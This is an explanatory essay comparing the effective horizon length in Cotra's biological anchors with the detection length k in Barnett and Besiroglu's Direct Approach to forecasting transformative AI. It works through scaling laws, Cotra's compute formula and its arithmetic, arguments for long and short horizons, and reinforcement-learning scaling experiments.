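# Horizon length in biological anchors and detection length in the Direct Approach

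## How the two methods turn a length into a compute estimate

Biological anchors and the Direct Approach are two methods of forecasting how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra developed biological anchors at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach at Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023).

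Each calculation includes a guessed length. In biological anchors it is the effective horizon length, H, which is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear with a given confidence whether a small change to the model improves its performance. In the Direct Approach it is k-performance, k, which is the average number of samples, here pieces of text, that a judge needs to reliably distinguish a model's output from a human expert's. These are different quantities, though both seem to concern how long a stretch of work an AI system must handle before it can change the world.

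### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Both forecasts count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means giving the network examples and adjusting the parameters so that its next predictions are slightly better. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and the model always predicts the next token.

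Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, or 6 × 10²³ for 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³. The forecasts involve so much more compute that people state the differences in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

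The score that training improves is the cross-entropy loss, the model's average surprise per token on real text. Some of that surprise is unavoidable, because writers are not fully predictable. Take an artificial text in which every token is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Its entropy is one bit per token (the surprise of a fair coin toss), and no model can do better than that. A model that always gives "yes" a 75% chance has a loss of about 1.21 bits. The extra 0.21 is the KL divergence, the part of the loss that a better model could remove. In general:

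loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The Direct Approach also uses the KL divergence to measure how quickly a judge can tell real text from the model's. An average token of real text would give a judge who knew both the text's true probabilities and the model's 0.21 bits of evidence that the model had not written it. When the KL divergence is small, the model predicts well and a judge needs a lot of text to tell its output from real text.

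A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or the data needed, from model size, data and compute. Barnett and Besiroglu use the one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model that the DeepMind team built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Barnett and Besiroglu treat E as the entropy of the text and the two shrinking terms as the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had already conjectured that distance from the noise floor is a more meaningful measure than total loss, since even a small decrease in that distance could mean a significant gain in quality.

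Researchers have no settled theory of why these laws hold. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes transformers (the standard architecture for language models) that follow scaling laws on random walks over graphs, where the data have no power-law structure. This counts against the common suggestion that scaling laws reflect power laws already present in the data. So a forecaster who extends a curve by ten orders of magnitude relies mostly on how well it has fitted so far.

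The bigger difficulty for forecasting is that a scaling law of this kind predicts a model's loss but not what a model with that loss can do. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Coverage Principle* that cross-entropy can be a poor predictor of performance on later tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead fits the best benchmark accuracy attainable at each compute budget, and the resulting boundary was comparatively stable over time for four of six tasks. This helps forecast performance on existing benchmarks, but there is no benchmark for TAI. A forecaster therefore has to assume what level of training would be enough, and the two methods make different assumptions about it.

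### Biological anchors

Cotra assumes that the human brain, as a working example of general intelligence, indicates how much computation TAI needs. She wrote the report to estimate when that much might become affordable. She released it as a draft that did not represent her employer's institutional view, and in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called its particular estimates "very much in flux". Since "the compute that trained the brain" has no single obvious meaning, she weighted six hypotheses. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report lists them as follows, with the remaining 10% of the weight on the possibility that all six are too low.

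| Hypothesis | What sets the compute requirement | Median, FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-based model size, H from 1 to 10³ subjective seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, as many parameters as the genome has bytes, long H | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-based model size, H from 10³ to 10⁶ subjective seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
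| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-based model size, H from 10⁶ to 10⁹ subjective seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight and differ only in H. All three use a model that has around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and performs around 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. (A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human can in one second, which for a language model is three or four words.) A scaling law gives the number of data points that a model of this size needs. H sets how long each data point lasts, from one second to about 32 years, so the compute estimate is proportional to H.

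*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* explains why the length of a data point varies so much with the intuition that H is the length of the feedback loop in learning a task. Someone balancing a pole on one hand finds out in under a second whether a movement helped, while someone running a company may wait years. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's report, Karnofsky writes that a million tries at an hour-long task take far more compute than a million tries at a one-second task. He adds that a model may not need the long tries if it can learn the long task in short pieces, as when it learns to write essays one sentence at a time. This possibility is a large part of why Cotra could not pin down H, which she named as her biggest source of uncertainty.

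### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a forecast with fewer free variables that experiments could test before TAI arrived. They objected that Cotra's final distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude and that models of its type make no predictions about intermediate milestones. Their own method extrapolates the loss of language models as compute grows, without reference to the brain, and estimates the loss at which a judge could no longer tell the output from an expert's within a long text. To connect loss to ability, they assume that if a judge cannot tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert, because any deficiency would let the judge tell them apart.

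The Direct Approach uses chess as an illustration. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, before she can reliably tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end well before that, so in any one game the program passes for a grandmaster and presumably plays at least about as well as one. For TAI, the method replaces the chess game with a piece of writing. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool built on the method, uses a scientific manuscript, on the view that an AI system whose scientific work passes for a scientist's could automate science, and that cheap automated science would be transformative. An average paper of 8.4 pages, at 500 words a page, is about 5,600 tokens. Human judges need more text than a perfect judge would, so the calculation also includes a slowdown factor for how many times more they need.

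Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound on the compute required. They point out that a program can play superb Go in a style that no human would mistake for human play, so competence does not imply indistinguishability. Imitating an expert closely over thousands of tokens may therefore be much harder than matching the expert's usefulness. Convergence Analysis, in a 2024 walk-through of the method, adds that AI might transform society by some route other than automating science, possibly sooner. Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" because it holds only for a given set of parameter values, including k. If k is too low, the real requirement could exceed the bound.

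### From compute to a date, and back to the lengths

To turn a compute requirement into a date, both methods project how fast compute will get cheaper, how much more AI developers will spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount needed. Cotra chose a median of about 2050. The current version of Epoch's interactive model has a median of 2029, though its creators say its outputs are not their all-things-considered view.

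The gap between those dates is a poor basis for comparing the lengths. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes Cotra's late date mainly to algorithmic progress, which she expected to run at about 30% a year but which ran at about 200%. Effective compute (physical compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 10.7-fold a year, where she had expected 3.6-fold. An error that large in the growth rates can move the date by decades even if H is correct. The lengths affect the compute requirement, so they should be compared by that effect.

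In the post introducing his method, Barnett contrasts it with biological anchors and calls k a "horizon length", nearly the same term Cotra had used for H. The two lengths may not correspond, since H is about learning from feedback and k is about detecting a difference. Another question is how much of each forecast's spread comes from its length rather than from the rest of the calculation.

The answers matter because the two estimates react so differently. Doubling H doubles the compute estimate. Doubling k multiplies it by roughly ninety, given the central exponents in Epoch AI's interactive model. (Barnett and Besiroglu do describe the relation between compute and k as linear, which could suggest that doubling one doubles the other. It is a straight line only on their chart, where both axes are logarithmic.)

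Suppose a forecaster decides that the relevant work is twice as long as she had thought. If H and k both measured the length of that work, she would have to raise the estimate based on H by a factor of two and the estimate based on k by a factor of ninety. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because an upper bound can rise faster than the quantity it bounds. But she can't apply a belief about task length from one forecast to the other without first checking that H and k measure the same length.

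## Effective horizon length in the neural-network anchors

Cotra thought the effective horizon length, H, could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years. That range alone spreads the compute estimate of the neural-network anchors over about eight orders of magnitude.

### What H measures

The effective horizon length, H, is how much data a developer needs to tell whether a small change to a model improved it. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, quotes Cotra's full definition, which lists factors that increase H: feedback that is sparse, noisy or biased; consequences that take a long time to play out or depend on chance; and kinds of input that are rare but very important to performance.

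If the change raises the model's chance of winning a game from 50% to 51%, the developer needs about 20,000 games with each version to be reasonably sure of the improvement, because each result depends partly on chance. That is two weeks of play per version if a game takes a minute, and more than two years if it takes an hour. An improvement half as large would require four times as many games, because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of results.

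A running score would give her evidence every few seconds instead of once per game. But if a player can raise its score in ways that don't help it win, the worse version may score higher. If the change matters only in a situation that comes up once in a thousand games, she needs at least a thousand times as many games.

H depends on how clear and frequent the feedback is, as well as on how long the task takes. A one-minute task with very noisy results can have a longer H than an hour-long task with clear ones. H tends to be longer in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, than in next-token prediction, where every token provides feedback.

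### From H to a compute estimate

Cotra calculates training compute with this formula:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP that the model performs per subjective second.
- H is the number of subjective seconds in one sample.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are the constants of a scaling law. K × P^α is the number of samples that a model with P parameters needs.

Cotra derives P from her central value for F, 10¹⁶. A typical neural network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, which is one run from input to output. She assumes that 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second would match human reading, speaking and reaction speeds, which gives a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She expects developers to aim for the higher values, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data. She chooses a ratio of about 30, which gives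 P = 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

Because P depends on F, an error in F affects both the compute per sample and the number of samples. If the model needs ten times the processing power, it also has ten times the parameters, and with α = 0.8 it needs 6.3 times the samples, so the compute estimate goes up 63-fold.

The value of α now looks too low. In a comment under nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a post about the Chinchilla paper, Jacob Hilton pointed out that data appear to grow in direct proportion to parameters, so that α is 1. For a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time, this raises the compute estimate tenfold, which is small compared with the range of H.

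The units of H are also a problem. In the definition, H is an amount of data, but in the formula it is a number of subjective seconds per sample. Data can be converted into subjective seconds using a person's reading speed, which is about a thousand words in five minutes. The "per sample" part is harder to justify. Scaling laws for language models count each token as one sample, but a single token isn't enough to tell whether a small change has improved a language model. By the definition, then, a language model's H should be much longer than one token.

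The definition and the formula are consistent if H is a relative measure. Suppose telling whether a change helped takes ten thousand times as much data in some problem as in next-token prediction, for a change of similar size and at the same level of confidence. Then one sample of that problem is as long as ten thousand tokens. On this reading, the level of confidence Cotra meant doesn't matter, because a stricter level raises the data requirement for both problems by the same factor. It still matters whether the same K and α hold for every problem once you adjust the length of a sample, which researchers have begun to test.

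### A worked example

In 2020 no model could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. Cotra used her formula to estimate what it would cost to train one. She assumed that the model would need to be larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹. People take several hours to get good at a new game, and she set H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the calculation goes as follows:

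samples = 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰

Train FLOP = 10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

The training run would cost $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price that Cotra called optimistic for 2020. She was not surprised that nobody had paid this much for a model with so little commercial value.

(Anyone who checks her arithmetic will notice that the printed expression has 10¹¹, the value of F, in the place where P belongs. That would give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of about $4 billion. Her stated result and her stated cost both match P = 3 × 10⁹, so the mistake is only in the expression.)

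If H in this example were one second instead of one hour, and everything else stayed the same, the training run would cost about $65,000. Many university groups could have afforded that, so the absence of such a model would need some other explanation.

### The three ranges

Cotra divides the possible values of H "somewhat arbitrarily" into three ranges, each three orders of magnitude wide. Within each range, the distribution is log-uniform, so in the short range H is as likely to be between 1 and 10 seconds as between 100 and 1,000. The lowest value, one second, is close to the horizon of the shortest problems that developers were already solving. The highest, about 32 years, is longer than people took to grow up and have children in the environment in which humans evolved.

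| Range | H, subjective seconds | Median H | Central values multiplied, FLOP | Median that Cotra reports, FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 1 to 10³ | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 10³ to 10⁶ | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 10⁶ to 10⁹ | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |

Cotra's text gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours instead of 10⁶ seconds (about 12 days). This must be a slip, since 8.8 hours is the median of the medium range. If the long range started there, it would span four and a half orders of magnitude, and its median would be about two months rather than the year she gives.

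The medians are more puzzling. All three are lower than the products of the central values, by factors of roughly 20, 7 and 2. The three calculations differ only in H, and each range of H is a thousand times the one before it, so the medians should also be a thousand times apart. Scaled from the median for the medium range, they should be near 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷.

In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Cotra described the span as 10³¹ to 10³⁸ "very roughly speaking". Epoch AI's summary gives 10³² for the short range and 10³⁷ for the long range. The difference probably comes from rounding the same numbers in opposite directions.

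That still leaves a gap of about a factor of seven in each range, which Cotra doesn't explain in her discussion of the medians. All the terms in her formula are probability distributions, and the values in the video-game example may not be their medians. The genome anchor, which uses the same formula with only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, provides a clue about which term is responsible. Its central values multiply to about 4 × 10³⁴, roughly twelve times the median of 3 × 10³³ that Cotra reports.

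A lower α would have reduced the estimates for the large models much more than the estimate for the small one. A lower F would have done the same, because F counts almost twice when P depends on it. Only a lower K reduces all four estimates equally. The most likely explanation is therefore that her distribution for K centres nearer 200 than 1,700. This is a guess from four heavily rounded numbers, and the gap is less than one order of magnitude anyway.

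### The argument for a long horizon

Why would anyone need to train a model on samples that last a year? Cotra's argument has three premises:

1. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.
2. Developers are unlikely to write a learning algorithm that efficient by hand, so they would have to train a model to be a good learner.
3. Natural selection made humans good learners over many generations, so it may take about one generation's worth of experience to tell which of two similar models is the better learner.

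If all three hold, H for this kind of training is somewhere between several months and several years.

Cotra argues that a transformative model would need human-like learning, because a model that can do only what its training data covered could not affect the economy enough. A transformative model would have to make the world economy grow about ten times faster, so that a model trained in 2020 would lead the economy to double by about 2024. She sees two ways for a single model to do this. It could take over a wide range of jobs, which would require picking up new skills at work as a human employee does. Or it could speed up research on some other transformative technology, which would require mastering new ideas with little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up.

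This is reasonable for one model acting alone. But Cotra also told Filan that many specialised models might together bring about transformative change before anyone can train a single model that could. If developers retrain the specialised models whenever the work changes, those models might not need to learn like a person.

The premise about learning algorithms is better supported. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same simple rule to every batch of examples. People become professional players of the video games *StarCraft* and *Dota* after a few years. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of *StarCraft*, and OpenAI Five trained on 7,000 subjective years of *Dota*. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, but it was still much less useful than a person for almost any job involving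 language.

Cotra suggests that people learn more efficiently than SGD because they can reason about what to conclude from each piece of information. She doubted that anyone would design a replacement for SGD that learned as efficiently as a person, since SGD had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use. Her alternative is meta-learning, in which SGD slowly produces a model that has its own, faster way of learning.

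GPT-3 was already a partial case of this. It could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although its developers had trained it only to predict the next token. Cotra replies that a person would know how to do these tasks from the description and could finish them in under a minute, which is what she would expect from a model with a short horizon. She may be right about GPT-3, but in replying this way she concedes that some ability to learn can come from training with a very short H. How far this ability goes as models grow is then an empirical question, which the argument from evolution can't settle.

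The premise about generations is the weakest. Cotra points out that many animals learn things their ancestors never encountered (dogs can learn to guide blind people, for instance) and infers that evolution selected for learning ability over hundreds of millions of generations. Since an average generation lasted several months or years, she treats that length as the "naive" default for how long it takes to compare two learners.

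But natural selection had no quicker test, since its only feedback was whether an animal survived and reproduced. A developer can instead test how well a model learns by giving it something to learn. Cotra's video-game example does this with a meta-learning task for which H is one hour. A horizon of a year follows only if the learning that matters takes about a year, as it might for someone entering a new field of research, and if performance on shorter tests predicts it poorly.

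Cotra also describes what long-horizon training could look like. Copies of a model might compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years, so that the more intelligent copies do better, much as more intelligent humans may have done among their peers. Or a model might spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judged the result. Such a model would have to run thousands of times faster than a human, or training would take far too long.

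In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky considers this kind of blind trial and error on long tasks an unlikely route to transformative AI. He finds the long range useful mainly as a bound on how hard the problem could be.

### The case for a shorter horizon

A job can have a shorter horizon than it seems to. Cotra's example is a model that answers customer-service calls. Its H can be shorter than the few minutes a call lasts, because much of what it has to learn is how to write sensible English, and for that H is closer to one token. The right reply also usually depends on what the customer has just said, not on how the call will end. Cotra thought that models trained on short problems like this could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the work people did in 2020.

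Most of her reasons for expecting a shorter H in transformative AI are ways of giving the model earlier feedback. One is imitation. A model can learn to act in ways that are hard to distinguish from an expert's, and since the expert already takes the long-term consequences into account, the model doesn't have to wait for them. (An expert's behaviour is also the standard that the Direct Approach uses to define k.)

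Human approval can also shorten the effective horizon. Cotra compares this to small children, who do homework and brush their teeth because adults approve of it now, although the benefits come years later. Developers can also train a separate, smaller model to predict what people would approve of. If judging an action takes fewer parameters than performing it, a modest number of human ratings is enough to train the smaller model, which can then rate the larger model's actions as often as needed.

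Both methods depend on people who know which actions work out well. People have this knowledge for tooth-brushing and probably for most professional work, but it is less clear that they have it for the research Cotra has in mind, where human overseers might not be able to keep up with the model.

Her next reason, which doesn't require that knowledge, is that people make long-term decisions by combining short steps of reasoning. Someone who sells her company can explain that she had no way to find enough new users, so the company was worth less than the offer. A developer could train a model on steps like these, have it combine many of them into one considered decision, and then train it to reach the same decision directly. The game-playing program AlphaZero learns this way. It searches through many possible moves, and its network learns to predict what the search will find.

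AI Futures Project describes long human projects in similar terms. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook using skills for shorter tasks, such as programming and raising money, and the ability to combine them and acquire new ones, rather than a special skill for twenty-year projects. The group concludes that going from one year to a hundred thousand years should take fewer new skills than going from one second to one day, although the two ratios are about the same. If this holds for training as well, most of the long range of H adds little difficulty. But Cotra's meta-learning argument is about this same ability to combine skills and acquire new ones, so someone who rejects a long H on these grounds still has to explain where the ability comes from.

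A model may also generalise from short problems to long ones. Cotra expects that a large enough model trained on arithmetic with numbers of increasing length would eventually handle numbers of any length, because learning the actual rules is the most natural way to do well on all of them. Arithmetic is a favourable example because its rules are the same at every length, whereas running a company for ten years involves problems that never come up in the first week.

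Even when a long-range skill does need long samples, it may need very few. In Cotra's toy example, a simulated body has to learn how to move, which is complicated but gives quick feedback. It also has to learn that moving left for 10,000 steps brings a reward, which takes a long time to find out but is very simple to remember. If the first skill takes N samples of one step each and the second takes M samples of 10,000 steps each, the average is:

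H = (N × 1 + M × 10⁴) / (N + M)

With N at one million and M at one hundred, H is about 2 steps.

Something like this seems to have happened with OpenAI Five. A game of *Dota* lasts about 20 minutes, but the program reached a strong level with a horizon of about 2 minutes, largely because its fast-paced combat was good enough to make up for mediocre strategy. Cotra takes this as some evidence that the toy example is realistic. It shows that a model can win without mastering the longest skills in a game that rewards shorter ones, but it is disputed whether transformative work is similar.

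Her remaining reasons concern which work the model does. Some valuable jobs include short episodes, such as a venture capitalist reading about a new company and deciding whether to invest, or a doctor taking on a new patient. A model that did only these parts well could be very valuable alongside people who did the rest. In some tasks, the model acts only at the beginning, and the consequences then unfold without it. Simulating them probably takes much less compute than running the model, so the wait adds little.

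Cotra expects developers to combine these methods, but thinks they would first need a lot of infrastructure and experience. She finds it more plausible that they could reduce H to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She says a more accurate version of her forecast would assign short horizons a higher probability over time.

### How to average over many horizons

A model usually learns several skills at once. A model playing *StarCraft* uses reflexes constantly, tactics a few times per game, and strategy over the whole game. Cotra describes three views of how such a mixture averages into a single H.

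On one view, nearly all the training compute goes into learning to predict what comes next. This gives the model concepts it can use for almost anything, so it needs only a little further training on longer tasks. If a model trains on 10¹⁴ one-second samples and then on a million one-day samples, the longer samples add less than 0.1% to the total, and H stays at about one second. Anyone who holds this view must believe that a million long samples, or whatever smaller number developers can afford, are enough.

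The opposite view is that some fixed share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must be long samples, because otherwise the model will never learn to learn. H is then at least that share of the long samples' length. If 1% of the samples last a year, H is more than three and a half days, even if all the others last a second.

The genome anchor can be treated as a version of this view, using the number of bytes in the genome to estimate how many long samples the model needs. Cotra is sceptical of it because, by the same logic, a model that learned new video games would need only as many hour-long samples as a mouse has bytes in its genome. Training such a model would have cost two to three million dollars, and people had tried to build one without success.

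The third view is a compromise in which longer samples are rarer. A share q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what is left goes to the next one, and so on. Cotra's figures match a series of ten horizons from one second to 10⁹ seconds, each ten times the last, with the longest getting all the remaining data. H is 4.4 years when q = 0.2 and 15 minutes when q = 0.8.

With q = 0.8, each step makes the samples ten times longer but only five times rarer, so each horizon adds more to the average than the one before. Only about one sample in two million lasts 32 years (10⁹ seconds), but those samples account for more than half of H. H therefore depends heavily on the longest horizon included. If the longest samples last 10⁶ seconds instead of 10⁹, H falls from 15 minutes to about two.

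At the turning point, q = 0.9, samples become rarer exactly as fast as they become longer, and H is only nine seconds. A forecaster who says that "most" of the training will be short could mean 80% or 90%, which differ by a factor of a hundred in compute.

Cotra began her research leaning towards the view that long samples dominate, and ended it very uncertain. In her experience, different intuitions about this question were an important reason people disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

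### Whether H belongs to the task or the training method

People often speak of the horizon length of a task, such as running a company, as if H were a property of the task itself. They have a good reason to want H to depend on the task. In the formula, the size of the brain determines F and P, and the scaling law determines K and α, so only H could make a personal assistant harder to train than a program that summarises articles. If H depended only on the training method, any two models of the same size trained by next-token prediction would need the same compute, however different their jobs.

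But all of Cotra's reasons for a shorter H, apart from those about choosing easier work, change how the model learns the task, not the task itself. She usually writes of the horizon length of an "ML problem" (a machine-learning problem), which includes the training data and the feedback as well as the task. She also writes that researchers could devise transformative problems with shorter horizons. So H depends on both the task and how the model is trained for it. For example, the H of running a company is much shorter for a model that learns by imitating managers than for one that learns from the company's eventual profits.

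A forecast then depends on the H of whichever working method needs the least compute, among those developers will know by the time they can afford that compute. That makes H partly a prediction about future research. This risks counting the same progress twice, because biological anchors already includes a separate estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed. A forecaster who lowers H over time has to check that her rate of algorithmic progress doesn't include the same savings.

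*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, draws a similar conclusion about training methods. If a model does most of its learning on short tasks and then transfers what it has learned, or works through progressively harder tasks, using the full horizon of the final task in the formula will overestimate the compute. The researcher suggests dividing training into phases, each with its own H, and adding up the compute. A language model would have an H of one token while it learns to predict text, and arguably a longer one while it learns from human ratings.

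That proposal still needs a value of H for each phase, and the researcher sees no easy way to get one. Fitting scaling laws to a task takes careful experiments that only a few organisations can run, and it works only for training methods that already exist. Reasoning about feedback loops is easier but probably gives too high a value, because someone learning to run a company gets most of the useful feedback long before the final results are in. The researcher would therefore keep a broad distribution like Cotra's, perhaps leaning towards its shorter end, because developers have kept finding ways to turn long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones.

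## Whether longer horizons need proportionally more training

Cotra's formula multiplies compute by H because she assumes that a problem with twice the horizon needs twice the data. She reasons that training is a long series of small changes to a model, so if it takes twice as much data to tell whether each change is an improvement, the whole series should take twice as much. She offered this as a first guess, without a derivation or experiment to support it.

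A reader of her draft asked why the relation should be linear, when data requirements might just as easily grow exponentially or logarithmically with H. Cotra agreed that this was a big uncertainty, and it led her to put more weight on the short-horizon anchor and on the possibility that all six anchors are too low. She still predicted that the relation would be linear in clean artificial cases. For example, if a developer inserts a blank screen after every frame of an Atari game, a model has to process twice as many frames to learn the same game.

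Adding blank screens to a game makes it longer but no harder to learn from. In most long tasks, other events happen between an action and its result, which makes it harder to tell which action caused the result.

### How a longer horizon adds noise

In reinforcement learning, training makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it. The developer has to choose how many later rewards to credit to each action. Crediting only the next reward misses delayed consequences, but if the next hundred are credited, most of them are unrelated to the action. These unrelated rewards add noise to the gradient, which is the algorithm's estimate of how to adjust the parameters.

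Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, worked out how much noise this adds in a simple case where every step is independent of the others. The algorithm counts the immediate reward in full and multiplies a reward k steps later by γ^k, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. They define an explicit horizon, h, by γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). At h = 1, only the immediate reward counts. If each reward has variance σ², the irrelevant later rewards add this much variance to the credit for one action:

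σ² × (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = (σ²/4) × (h + 1/h − 2)

Once h is large, this grows in proportion to h. The gradient also has some variance that doesn't depend on h, because the task itself is noisy. Averaging over c times as much data divides the variance by c, so a developer can cancel the extra noise with proportionally more data. The total requirement should then be roughly:

samples = a + b × h

The constant a is the amount of training the task would need if every reward were credited to the right action, and b is the additional training needed for each further step of horizon. Both depend on the model and on the level of performance the developer wants.

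Suppose a is a million samples and b is 10,000. Doubling h from 10 to 20 raises the requirement by only 9%, from 1.1 to 1.2 million. Doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by 91%, from 11 to 21 million. So data requirements become proportional to h only when h is long enough for the second term to dominate.

### The test on handwritten digits

To test this, Hilton and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. At each step an agent sees a random digit, names it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Because the agent's answers don't affect later digits, the researchers could lengthen the horizon by raising γ without changing the task.

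They varied h from 1 to 256, trained networks from 1/64 to 8 times a default size on about 34 million digits each, and counted how many digits each network needed to reach 99% accuracy. As predicted, the counts closely followed a straight line with an intercept, although the fit was worse for short horizons and for larger networks. At very short horizons the count fell as h rose, probably because the training settings were poorly tuned.

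This doesn't contradict Cotra, because h and H are different. The explicit horizon h is the number of steps over which the algorithm assigns credit, whereas H also covers sparse rewards and other noise. If H stays the same throughout training, data requirements are proportional to it almost by definition. But a forecaster can't observe H for a task that nobody has trained a model to do, so she has to guess it from something like the task's duration. If she assumes that a task a thousand times longer has an H a thousand times longer, she ignores the intercept a and overestimates H. The size of the error depends on a, and Hilton and colleagues don't know whether a is negligible in any realistic task.

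### Results from video games

Biological anchors also requires that H not affect the exponent α, since the formula uses the same α for every problem. If a longer horizon raised α, it would increase the training required for large models more than for small ones, and experiments on small models would understate the effect for a brain-sized model.

Hilton and colleagues measured exponents for the digit task, for three games from Procgen (a set of simple video games with computer-generated levels), and for a one-on-one version of *Dota 2*. Game scores are hard to fit a curve to because they don't improve smoothly. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. So the researchers rated each agent by the least compute a model of any size would need to match its score. Measured this way, performance followed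 a power law in model size and amount of play, much as loss does for language models.

The best model size for a compute budget C then grows as C^a′. The exponent a′ was 0.40 to 0.65 for Procgen, 0.66 to 0.80 for the digits and about 0.76 for *Dota 2*. The most careful measurement for language is about 0.50. Since compute is proportional to model size times data, Cotra's α equals (1 − a′)/a′. The language result gives α = 1, and the full range of a′ from 0.40 to 0.80 gives α from 1.5 down to 0.25. For a model 100,000 times larger than those a forecaster has data on, the training data needed varies by about six orders of magnitude across that range, almost as much as the uncertainty about H.

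Much of the variation in exponents between domains may be measurement error. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their exponents literally, and say careful measurement might give 0.5 in every domain. In the digit task, a longer horizon mostly raised the compute needed by a similar factor at every model size, as Cotra's formula requires. The exponent also changed somewhat, but the larger networks hadn't trained long enough at long horizons for a reliable measurement, so the experiment can't rule out an effect on α.

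Constant factors varied far more clearly. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on *Dota 2* as on the digits with h = 1, although the two exponents were similar. Among generative models, images needed only about 20 times as much training as language. This variation supports Cotra's idea that some problems need vastly more training than others for a model of the same size. It is weaker evidence that horizon length is the reason, because *Dota 2* differs from naming digits in many other ways. Hilton and colleagues say only that horizon length is a plausible mechanism.

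When someone asked Hilton whether the results should raise or lower forecasts, he said it depended on what the forecaster had expected. The intercept means training takes less compute than strict proportionality to h would imply. But the analysis leaves out sparse rewards, which could raise the requirement. Because the results support some assumptions of the neural-network anchors, a forecaster might also give those anchors more weight, which could move her overall estimate in either direction.

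In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Epoch researcher Pablo Villalobos thought it more likely than not that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. He found that the theoretical evidence weakly supported this and that the experimental evidence was inconclusive. Measured exponents differ a lot between tasks, but he didn't count this as a refutation, because the early measurements for language had turned out to be wrong.

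His main objection was that H is too hard to measure in practice, and that curricula (sequences of progressively harder tasks) and transfer make a task's full horizon a poor guide to it. He tentatively concluded that H can't in practice give quantitative forecasts for transformative AI, though it may still offer qualitative insight. That conclusion could hold even if the linear law is exactly right.

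### When feedback comes only at the end

An untrained agent naming digits is right about one time in ten, so it gets some reward to learn from immediately. An agent that must complete forty steps correctly before it gets any reward may never get one. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes ten steps in 35% of attempts, twenty in 12% and forty in 1.5%. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so the average number of attempts per success grows exponentially with length.

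*h1* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason over many steps, includes a proof that, in a simplified model, the number of attempts needed for each update grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that training starts on full-length problems and rewards only a correct final result.

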